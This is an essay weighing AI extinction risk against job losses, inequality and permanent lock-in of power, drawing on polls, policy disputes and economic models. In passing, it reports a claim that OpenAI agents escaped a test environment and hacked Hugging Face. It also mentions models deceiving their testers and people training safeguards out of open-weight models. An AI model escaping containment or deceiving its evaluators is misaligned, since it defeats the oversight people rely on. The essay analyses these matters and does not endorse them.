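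If extinction were certain, this would favour preventing it, since losing 40 years of life is a much stronger complaint than losing 1.25 years and a quarter of one's pay. But extinction is only a risk, and contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. If we discount each complaint by its probability, a one percentage point risk of extinction takes 0.4 expected years of life from each person, which is less than the 1.25 years that a worker who is sure to lose their job can expect to lose. Leaving aside the worker's lost pay, the risk would have to exceed about 3 percent before anyone else's complaint was as strong. On this version of contractualism, helping a single worker could come before removing a 1 percent risk of extinction, even though removing the risk would save billions more expected years of life in total.

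I find that hard to accept, and many contractualists would probably want to avoid it too. They could let us add up complaints of fairly similar size. A loss of 0.4 years is about a third of a loss of 1.25, so it may be close enough to count, and 8.2 billion such complaints would then easily outweigh the larger ones. They could instead ignore probability and compare only what people would lose if the worst happened. But then a tiny risk of death would always outweigh a certain loss of income, and it would be hard to justify letting anyone drive. Contractualism still weakens the argument from future generations, for much the same reason that person-affecting views do.

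A complaint about injustice need not depend on the size of the harm. Suppose a company trains a model on an illustrator's life's work, then sells pictures in the same style until the illustrator stops getting commissions. The illustrator can object that the company took something and owes something in return. The company can't refuse to pay on the grounds that AI might kill everyone, just as a driver who injures a cyclist can't refuse to pay on the grounds that malaria kills more people. Similarly, if millions of people's writing and work made AI possible, they may have a claim on its profits even if they haven't lost their jobs. Courts and legislatures would have to decide whether that claim is enforceable, but the risk of extinction doesn't invalidate it.

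Preventing extinction can justify leaving a debt unpaid, but only when paying it would conflict with that goal. Someone who puts extinction first could point out that almost everyone would accept not paying the illustrator if paying would somehow cause human extinction. But a company can usually pay royalties out of its profits and also test its models for danger.

### Should AI safety include the future of work?

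Hazra and colleagues want AI safety researchers to make the future of work a priority. They think the field concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential threats, when the greatest immediate risk may be damage to people's agency and dignity at work. Part of their evidence is a study of an online labour market after ChatGPT's release, in which the weekly number of posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent compared with jobs that rely on manual skills.

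They also warn of risks beyond unemployment. For instance, students who let AI solve their practice problems may do worse on their own later, and writers and artists may lose income to models trained on their work. Their recommendations include better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties based on how much each copyright owner's work contributed to a model's output. They do not recommend slowing AI down, because they expect that development would just move to another country or company.

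Hazra and colleagues give two replies to people who think AI safety should deal only with catastrophes. One draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from one that builds up gradually as institutions weaken. They argue that falling prosperity and impaired learning could polarise society and lead to a gradual catastrophe. If they are right, independence is false. But this argument makes jobs important only as a means of preventing catastrophe. It also needs evidence that economic disruption on the expected scale would have such effects. The paper's comparison with the Industrial Revolution provides little, since that upheaval caused great hardship but did not end in extinction or permanent collapse.

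Their other reply is that people are bad at estimating long-term catastrophic risks, so AI safety should not focus only on them. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on one estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because an unreliable estimate of 5 percent could be too low as easily as too high. Forecasts of job loss are unreliable too. Advertisements for freelance coders fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, but several years later the payroll data still show no widespread displacement.

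These replies count against focusing only on catastrophe, but they do not establish what the paper's title implies, that work should come first. When Hazra and colleagues answer the objection directly, they argue only for a "balanced position" in which AI safety covers both catastrophe and the future of work. That position is easier to defend, and the life-years comparison is compatible with it.

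Some of Hazra and colleagues' recommendations also suit the people they address better than others. Governments have to reform unemployment insurance and unions have to negotiate contracts, but AI researchers can contribute more to tracing whose work a model learned from, or to measuring whether a new system replaces workers or helps them. One recommendation could conflict with preventing catastrophe. To weaken the largest companies, Hazra and colleagues want researchers to focus on AI with open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that determine how a model behaves. People who download them can also try to train the model's safeguards away, so someone worried about catastrophic misuse might support the unemployment insurance reform and the royalties but oppose the open weights.

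## Whether work on the two problems competes

The third premise, better use of effort, is that work on jobs and inequality takes money, people or attention away from work on extinction, and that those resources would do more good if used to prevent extinction. Both claims can be false even if extinction is by far the larger problem.

### Where the next dollar does the most good

A donor with $10 million cannot solve either problem, so the money should go to the problem where it would do the most good, which may not be the larger one.

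In the earlier comparison, extinction would mean 328 billion years of life lost, about 5,000 times the 62.5 million lost if 50 million workers were displaced. Suppose that $10 million of safety research would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that a $10 million campaign for better unemployment insurance would prevent a thousandth of the harm to displaced workers. Suppose also that donors fund the most promising projects first, so each further $10 million achieves a third as much as the one before. The table shows the expected years of life saved.

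| Spending | Safety research | Unemployment insurance campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 328,000 | 62,500 |
| Second $10 million | 109,000 | 21,000 |
| Third $10 million | 36,000 | 7,000 |

A donor with $30 million should spend the first $20 million on research and the last $10 million on the campaign, where it would save 62,500 years instead of 36,000. These effects are made up, and different ones could change the answer. If the research were a tenth as effective, the campaign should get the first $10 million as well.

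Diminishing returns may favour work against extinction. Rich countries spend many billions of dollars a year on unemployment benefits and retraining. By comparison, Müller and Spielkamp report in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had directed $336 million to research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). Some very good safety projects may therefore still lack money. But most welfare spending pays benefits under existing rules, and probably little of it goes on planning for AI that replaces whole occupations, so such planning could be neglected too.

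People are harder to move between the two problems than money is. A tax official who knows how companies shift profits abroad could help design a tax on AI profits, but could do little to find out why a model deceives its testers. Suppose a labour economist who switched to safety research would get a tenth as much done as an experienced researcher. The switch would be worthwhile only if an hour of the experienced researcher's work did more than ten times as much good as an hour of the economist's present work. It might, but the economist would also need years of training, and the argument for switching is supposed to be strongest when time is short.

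Soares left open whether economists who work on unemployment insurance could do anything useful about extinction. Some can; Jones, for example, has modeled how much to spend on AI risk. The premise that work on the two problems competes is more plausible for students who have not yet chosen a career, donors who could support either cause, and legislators, who can pass only so many bills in a session.

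### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the focus on extinction also believe that the two problems compete, but they fear that concern about extinction will distract from the harm AI is doing now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and replies to. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears of human extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

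Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in automated systems, Müller and Spielkamp make a fuller case. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could inform each other. But they object that longtermists count so many future people that no violation of rights today could matter as much, so "one framework is designed to override the other". They also think the focus on long-term risks benefits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for harms that would cost them money now.

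Some longtermist arguments do work this way. But the ratio is much smaller if we count only people now alive, and even a longtermist has to compare the value of additional work on each problem. The $336 million is also weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because the donors might otherwise have funded malaria nets or pandemic research rather than anything to do with jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on how such narratives affect public opinion. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group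 read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the third experiment, people rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones.

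One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. So a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

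The experiments measured what individuals think after reading a few headlines. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a minister with one research budget or one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose. The main tests also examined whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, whereas the third premise requires the reverse, that attention to jobs reduces concern about extinction.

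### What institutions have done

Institutions could behave differently from survey respondents. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' case as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

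Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, as executives are in many industries, but tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks, since present failures also damage their brands. Google, for example, stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones.

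California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's earlier finding that organisations working on present harms kept their funding as concern about extinction grew.

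They concede that some distraction could occur in practice. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, may help with today's harms but do little to reduce the risk of extinction, so a company with one budget for both would have to choose. They conclude only that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported. This seems fair for the period they cover, though we cannot tell from their evidence what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk.

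The critics have better evidence in a dispute over European law. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess "systemic" risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice tells them how to comply. In March 2025 the code's third draft still required companies to assess dangers such as loss of control over a model, but made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the optional risks included bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, who had helped negotiate the Act, protested to the European Commission in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that this "was never the intention".

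It is less clear that fear of extinction caused the change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters' reason was that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know all the ways other companies will use it, so those companies should answer for violations of rights. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* attributes the change to corporate pressure. The final code still left fundamental rights off the main list, although Benifei said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the negotiators had secured important provisions on them. The dispute was about rights rather than jobs, but a campaigner for workers could reasonably worry that jobs would be moved to an optional list in the same way.

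The British government also narrowed the work of its AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023 to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks (LBC, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told a parliamentary committee that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). He added that other parts of his department were working on bias. If they had enough money to do it well, this was a division of labour, and specialists in each problem may have gained from it. The new focus also included fraud and child sexual abuse, so extinction was not the only priority.

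In the United States, some politicians have taken up both problems. Senator Blumenthal, who had treated Altman's warning about extinction as one about jobs, later joined Senator Josh Hawley in proposing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, and its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers both loss of control and a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. Hawley also supported a separate bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI every quarter, according to Sen. Warner's office (2025). But proposing a bill takes little effort, and Congress might have to choose between the two problems only when it decides which bill to pass.

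### Jobs or extinction as a way to engage the public

Campaigners against extinction might gain support by talking about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

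Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality was also one of the weaker themes, except among people aged 25 to 34. So a campaigner who hopes to win people over with economic concerns should probably talk about their jobs rather than inequality.

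This method ranks messages against each other, so the weakest theme might still persuade many people. People may also not do what they say they would. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the danger to politics. In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told some of 2,440 American adults that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income.

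Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of a message that combined both concerns. In July and August, the research firm asked focus groups of conservatives and liberals to react to a script that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, which persuaded many liberals but not conservatives. In the second, it described how OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible.

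These results suggest that concern about jobs can lead people towards concern about catastrophe, contrary to the third premise. But they come from focus groups rather than a representative sample. Engagious also did not report a comparison with a script that left jobs out, so the real incident may explain most of the effect.

Engagious also found that people supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants those policies may not need to mention extinction. But Krueger and Soares want much more, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence probably still have to explain the danger at some point.

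For now, both problems may lose more attention to other issues than to each other. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. About 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If a campaign about jobs raised that share to 20 percent, people worried about extinction might also find it easier to get attention.

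### Which policies help with both problems?

Whether the two causes compete also depends on what their supporters ask for. The table gives the most likely direct effects of several policies.

| Policy | Risk of extinction | Jobs and inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down | Lower, if the delay covers dangerous systems | Slower job losses, but later benefits |
| Public oversight | Lower, if it covers dangerous abilities | Better, if it also covers effects on workers |
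| Income support | Little change | Better |
| Alignment research | Lower | Little change |
| Faster growth through AI | Higher | More wealth to share, but faster job losses |
| Open release of models | Higher, through misuse | Less power for the largest companies |
| Central control of AI | Possibly lower | More power in a few hands |

A slowdown helps with both problems only if it covers the right activities. Limits on deployment, such as a rule against replacing call-centre staff with AI too quickly, would give workers time to retrain or retire, but would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only in its own laboratory. The international ban on more powerful AI that Krueger proposes would cover laboratories, but employers could go on replacing workers with the systems they already had. Any slowdown would also delay medical advances, which was Bostrom's reason for not waiting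 too long.

Public oversight could start with familiar harms and expand. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which they think could later help prevent catastrophe. They admit that politicians might instead stop at a shallow measure, such as age limits on chatbots. Even a strong regulator would need different tests for each problem, because an audit showing that a model can't help build a biological weapon does nothing to protect a translator's job.

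Income support and alignment research compete for public money, but neither directly makes the other's problem worse. Paying displaced workers could affect AI safety only indirectly, for example by calming labour unrest that would have slowed AI development.

The third premise is more plausible where a policy helps with one problem by making the other worse. A government that cared only about living standards might subsidise data centres and remove safety rules, because faster growth would bring in more tax to compensate displaced workers. If this left less time to make powerful systems safe, the same workers would face a higher risk of dying. As in Jones's models, a risk of one or two percentage points could then outweigh even very rapid growth.

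Openly releasing AI models, which Hazra and colleagues favour as a way to weaken the largest companies, creates a similar conflict. Swoboda and colleagues warn that AI can give more people the expert knowledge to make biological weapons, and point to researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it. A regulator could reduce the conflict by allowing open release only for models without dangerous abilities, though it would need reliable tests for those abilities.

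Central control of AI reverses the trade-off. A single international project could stop companies from racing each other and keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would give the people who ran it enormous power over everyone else, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of an authoritarian world government. Paying every citizen a share of the profits would spread the money more fairly, but the same few people would still control the AI.

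## Permanent inequality among survivors

Suppose a few people gain control of AI and nobody dies. If they lose control after ten years, people living a million years from now may care about that decade as little as we care about a bad pharaoh's reign. But if they never lose it, they decide what kind of future everyone else gets. The fourth premise, Independence, is that economic outcomes have no such lasting effects, so it is false if AI could make an unequal distribution of wealth or power permanent.

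### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence is the lasting influence of an early event or choice on later outcomes that could have gone otherwise. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the liberal values that the founders wrote into the US Constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, although different founders might have chosen different ones. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of society, such as who holds power, is very unlikely to change. MacAskill imagines an auction of distant star systems. The richest bidders would get most of the systems and might keep them forever, because the enormous distances between stars would probably make a system much easier to defend than to attack.

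Almost every economic event has some path dependence, but it rarely matters here because MacAskill looks for effects that last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and make the future predictably better or worse. A recession changes who meets whom, and therefore who is alive a century later, but nobody can say whether this improves the distant future.

### How the owners of AI could pull away

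In 2013, Thomas Piketty argued that the rich tend to pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, machines needed workers to operate them, so when rich people bought more machines, each extra machine earned less, each worker became more valuable, and wages rose. Trammell and Patel think this will probably change because robots will be able to operate the machines.

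If machines can do every job, a new machine no longer needs a worker to operate it, and it stays useful however many other machines there are. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of national income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel expect this share to approach 100 percent once labour is no longer a bottleneck. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also expect the owners of capital to collect nearly all income, specifically those who own the computers and robots that AI software runs on, because they think this hardware will be the scarce input.

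Capital is spread less evenly than the ability to work. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

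Differences in saving would then widen the gap further. Suppose capital earns 30 percent a year and two families start with equal fortunes. If one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 80 percent, their fortunes grow by 27 and 24 percent a year. After a century the first family is about 11 times richer than the second, and a family that started with nothing still has nothing. Rich investors can also earn higher returns, because they can buy into promising private companies before the public can. Since 2000, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent.

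Today, people without capital can rise by working, and a talented founder can beat a much richer rival because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX with far more money, and still fell behind. But anyone who could afford the computers could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer, and investors could even start companies without a human founder. Money could therefore matter more than ever once AI does all the work, though some people expect it to stop mattering.

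Poorer countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and methods that make their workers more productive. That doesn't help if nobody needs the workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but income from natural resources is only about 5 percent of the world's total.

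Great fortunes have usually not lasted, because heirs spend them, wars destroy them and governments seize them. Trammell and Patel think AI could make it easier to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending the money. Owners might also live for centuries, or train AI to imitate them after they die. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind and put a copy in every position in the government, the police and the army.

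Laws could become just as durable. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand and uphold the constitution, put that AI in charge of the military and police robots, and store copies of it in several places. The government could periodically reload the original AI to check that later versions still had the same goals. If the constitution banned taxes on existing fortunes, a later majority could not introduce them.

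The owners would not need all of this technology at the start. A group that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those 20 to gain another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

### Falling returns and taxes

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts it would reach 100 percent. For that to happen while people can still earn something, capital would have to keep accumulating forever, which requires that the return on a new machine never fall below what investors need. Rapid progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, a new chip must earn 33 percent a year, however many chips already exist.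 Once land or energy runs short, returns could fall below that, and capital's share might level off at 70 or 80 percent.

Workers could do well in such an economy. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 to 20 percent, total wages would still more than triple, and people could use part of their pay to buy capital. If Albrecht is right, everyone's position is less likely to become permanent. But owners would still receive most of the income, and people who couldn't find work would have no pay to buy capital with.

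Governments could also tax the owners. Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. They expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need the promise of a high income to work hard, and voters tend to think inherited fortunes are less deserved than salaries. However, capital will also become easier to move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. With a return of 5 percent a year, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but with a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

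Albrecht objects that workers would pay for a capital tax through lower wages. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and the government takes half, machines have to earn 8 percent before tax. Firms will then buy fewer machines, and each worker will produce and earn less. This is a good reason for caution while most people live on wages. But a fully automated economy has few wages left to reduce, and the tax revenue could support people without work. The main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

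Taxing consumption instead might avoid much of that cost. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi discusses this proposal by Tom Holden, who thinks we should care about inequality in what people consume rather than in what they own. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, need not discourage saving. But the same people would still own the machines, so the tax would not stop them from using their wealth to gain power.

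*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes in a computer model. Taxes on wealth reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, even though rich people in the model could hide assets or move them abroad. Income taxes combined with a basic income left the coefficient almost unchanged. In countries that import their AI, foreigners gradually came to own about 70 percent of the capital, and a wealth tax on residents did not apply to them. Taxing the AI companies' local revenue, or the fees sent abroad, worked better. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a country could protect its people's incomes for years while losing ownership of its economy.

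Growiec and colleagues favour either a basic income funded by capital taxes or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the machines. The two might pay people the same amount in the short run. Shares may protect better against lock-in, because a government can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate everyone's shares, though a government with an obedient robot army might be able to do both.

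### Does it matter who owns the galaxies?

Inequality could last for a million years without making the future much worse. thezvi would gladly accept a thousand times today's wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned whole galaxies. But Patel thinks so much inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone were rich. Someone who cares only about well-being should probably agree with thezvi, because the extra galaxies would do little for their owner and everyone else would be far better off than now.

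But thezvi's example assumes that the comfortable majority are secure. The investor Paul Graham, whom thezvi quotes, thinks people have good reason to fear that the rich will turn their wealth into political power. If the owners also controlled the police and the army, everyone else would depend on their generosity, and a generous owner might have a cruel successor or become cruel after 500 years. MacAskill points out that a dictator is also more likely than most people to be a narcissist or a sadist.

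The owners would also decide what to do with nearly all of the universe's resources. They might create trillions of happy people, leave the stars empty or build monuments to themselves. Their choice could make an enormous difference to the value of the future, even if everyone on Earth had a comfortable income.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, we can usually set such differences aside, because any future that avoids existential catastrophe counts as acceptable. MacAskill and Assadi explain in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* that the rule makes most sense if futures are either near-worthless or near-best, with little in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

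If Dichotomy is true, an unequal future must be either near-worthless or near-best. A near-worthless future already counts as an existential catastrophe, and making a near-best one fairer would add very little. Without Dichotomy, a future could be worth 40 or 70 percent as much as the best one, and raising its value from 40 to 70 percent might be better than slightly reducing the risk of extinction.

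Following Maxipok could then do harm. Someone following it would choose MacAskill and Assadi's authoritarian world government, described earlier, because it removes a 1 percent risk of extinction, even though it makes the future 5 percent worse. The table compares the expected value of the future at different levels of risk, assuming a free future is worth 100.

| Risk the government would remove | Without the government | With the government |
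|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 95 |
| 5% | 95 | 95 |
| 10% | 90 | 95 |

The government makes the world better off if the risk is 10 percent and worse off if it is 1 percent. In this example, the government is worth having only if the percentage risk it removes is larger than the percentage of the future's value it destroys. The same test applies to a single company that controls all advanced AI to keep it safe. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reasonably accept a lot of permanent inequality in return for survival, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should accept very little.

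### Would a surviving society correct itself?

One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent society that survives will eventually work out what is right and do it. On this view, humanity could start with a few trillionaires and still reach a near-best future after enough centuries of debate.

Extreme wealth might even help, because a person can use only so many houses, and a rich enough owner who cares even slightly about morality could end up spending nearly everything on moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit. An owner might want to collect star systems or live as long as possible, and if many people want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Owners who do act on moral beliefs may be mistaken, and might fill galaxies with temples to their god. A dictator could also learn what is right and not care, or avoid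 hearing the arguments.

A reader of the authors' forum summary offered another argument for convergence, that people who sincerely want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree as they share their evidence. But this works only if the people in power want to do what is right, because someone who just wants their own family to stay in power has no reason to change their mind.

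Dichotomy could also be true if a fairly good society were already close to the best possible one. It is hard to believe that any future could be a thousand times better than one with 100 billion happy people who are free, at peace and in no danger of poverty. If none could be, many surviving societies might come close to the maximum, including some very unequal ones. MacAskill and Assadi answer that badness probably has no such limit, since few people would put a limit on the badness of suffering. A future ruled by a cruel elite could therefore be bad to very different degrees, and making it less bad would be worth a great deal.

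The remaining defence assumes the opposite, that the best use of resources is vastly better than ordinary uses. If so, almost any future that isn't devoted to the best use is nearly worthless by comparison. But different people will probably own different resources. If owners who want the best use control 30 percent of resources, the future could be worth about 30 percent of the maximum. The distribution of ownership would then largely determine how good the future is.

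Another reader thought that dividing the universe among a huge number of groups would support Dichotomy, because the groups' differences would average out and nobody could do much to change the average. This may be right for millions of owners with varied values, but it is less convincing for the handful of AI companies and governments that might do the dividing.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that we should be uncertain about the three defences, without claiming to have refuted them all. They argue that this uncertainty is enough to make it unreasonable to act as if every future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible.

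### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb, and one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb. The relevant test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow another rule. Another commenter pointed out that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

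Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, that perhaps most lock-ins that predictably keep us from the best futures would destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. A permanent ruling class that wasted nearly all of the universe's resources would be one such catastrophe. If so, someone who follows Maxipok by trying to prevent existential catastrophes would already be trying to prevent the worst kinds of inequality.

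This is a fair defence of Maxipok, but it does not help the argument that jobs and inequality are unimportant. That argument also depends on Independence, the premise that economic outcomes do not affect the chance of catastrophe. If permanent inequality can be an existential catastrophe, and how governments distribute AI's profits affects its likelihood, then economic outcomes do affect that chance. The people who care most about the long run have a reason to prevent a future worth 5 percent of the best one, whether or not we call it an existential catastrophe.

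### Do the effects wash out?

A better defence of independence is that only extinction is permanent. Empires fall, religions split and countries rewrite their constitutions, so the distribution of wealth in 2040 may affect the year one million no more than the distribution of cattle in the Bronze Age will.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, inventions upset the existing order and rivals invade. Advanced AI could weaken all these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely and design their successors, there might eventually be little left to invent, and a single world power would have no rivals. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly in ways other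 than extinction or an AI takeover. He and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

These are personal judgements, and history can't test them because no past ruler had such technology. AI enforcement might also be less stable than MacAskill expects. One reader of the forum summary suggested that an AI with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, which could change the meaning of the concepts in those goals. An AI told to protect "property" might understand the word very differently after a thousand years. But anyone who relies on this objection has to be confident that every form of lock-in will fail, which is a strong claim about technology nobody has built.

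Doubts about lasting effects also undermine some of the usual priorities of people who worry about extinction. MacAskill and Assadi note that if only the survival of some civilisation matters, there is little long-term reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI civilisation would probably replace ours.

### Should alignment come first?

thezvi raises an objection to Trammell and Patel that many people worried about extinction would share. Their scenario assumes that humans still own the capital, control the AI and can rely on property law after machines have surpassed them at everything. If alignment fails, nobody's shares will be worth anything. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, compares relying on human property rights at that point to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

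This is a good reason to put more effort into alignment. But as with the pension reform earlier, a risk of failure reduces the expected value of fair ownership and does not eliminate it.

We also can't wait until alignment is solved before deciding who should benefit. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that whoever aligns a superintelligence has to choose what to align it with. If engineers make it obey its company's board, they also give the board enormous power over everyone else. By the time a government sets up a commission on fair ownership, the board may be able to ignore it. Technical researchers can work on obedience while lawyers and legislators work on whom the AI should obey, but both groups have to finish at about the same time.

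### Which economic outcomes would last?

A decade of high unemployment would probably not affect the distant future much. The men who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s suffered for decades, but people born later grew up in a different economy. Even a severe slump would be small compared with a mild permanent loss. If unemployment made the world 5 percent worse for ten years, the total loss would equal half a year of the world's well-being. If unfair ownership made it 1 percent worse for a million years, the loss would equal 10,000 years. A policy that cut the chance of that permanent loss by one in a thousand would save the equivalent of 10 years, or 20 times as much as preventing the slump.

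Unemployment could have lasting effects if it came just before everyone's economic position became fixed. Suppose a laid-off translator sells her shares to pay the rent, and five years later shares are almost the only source of income. Her grandchildren may be poor because she once lacked a few months' wages. A country that lost its export income could likewise have to sell its power stations and data centres to foreigners. Temporary income support in those years might therefore do more long-term good than much larger payments later.

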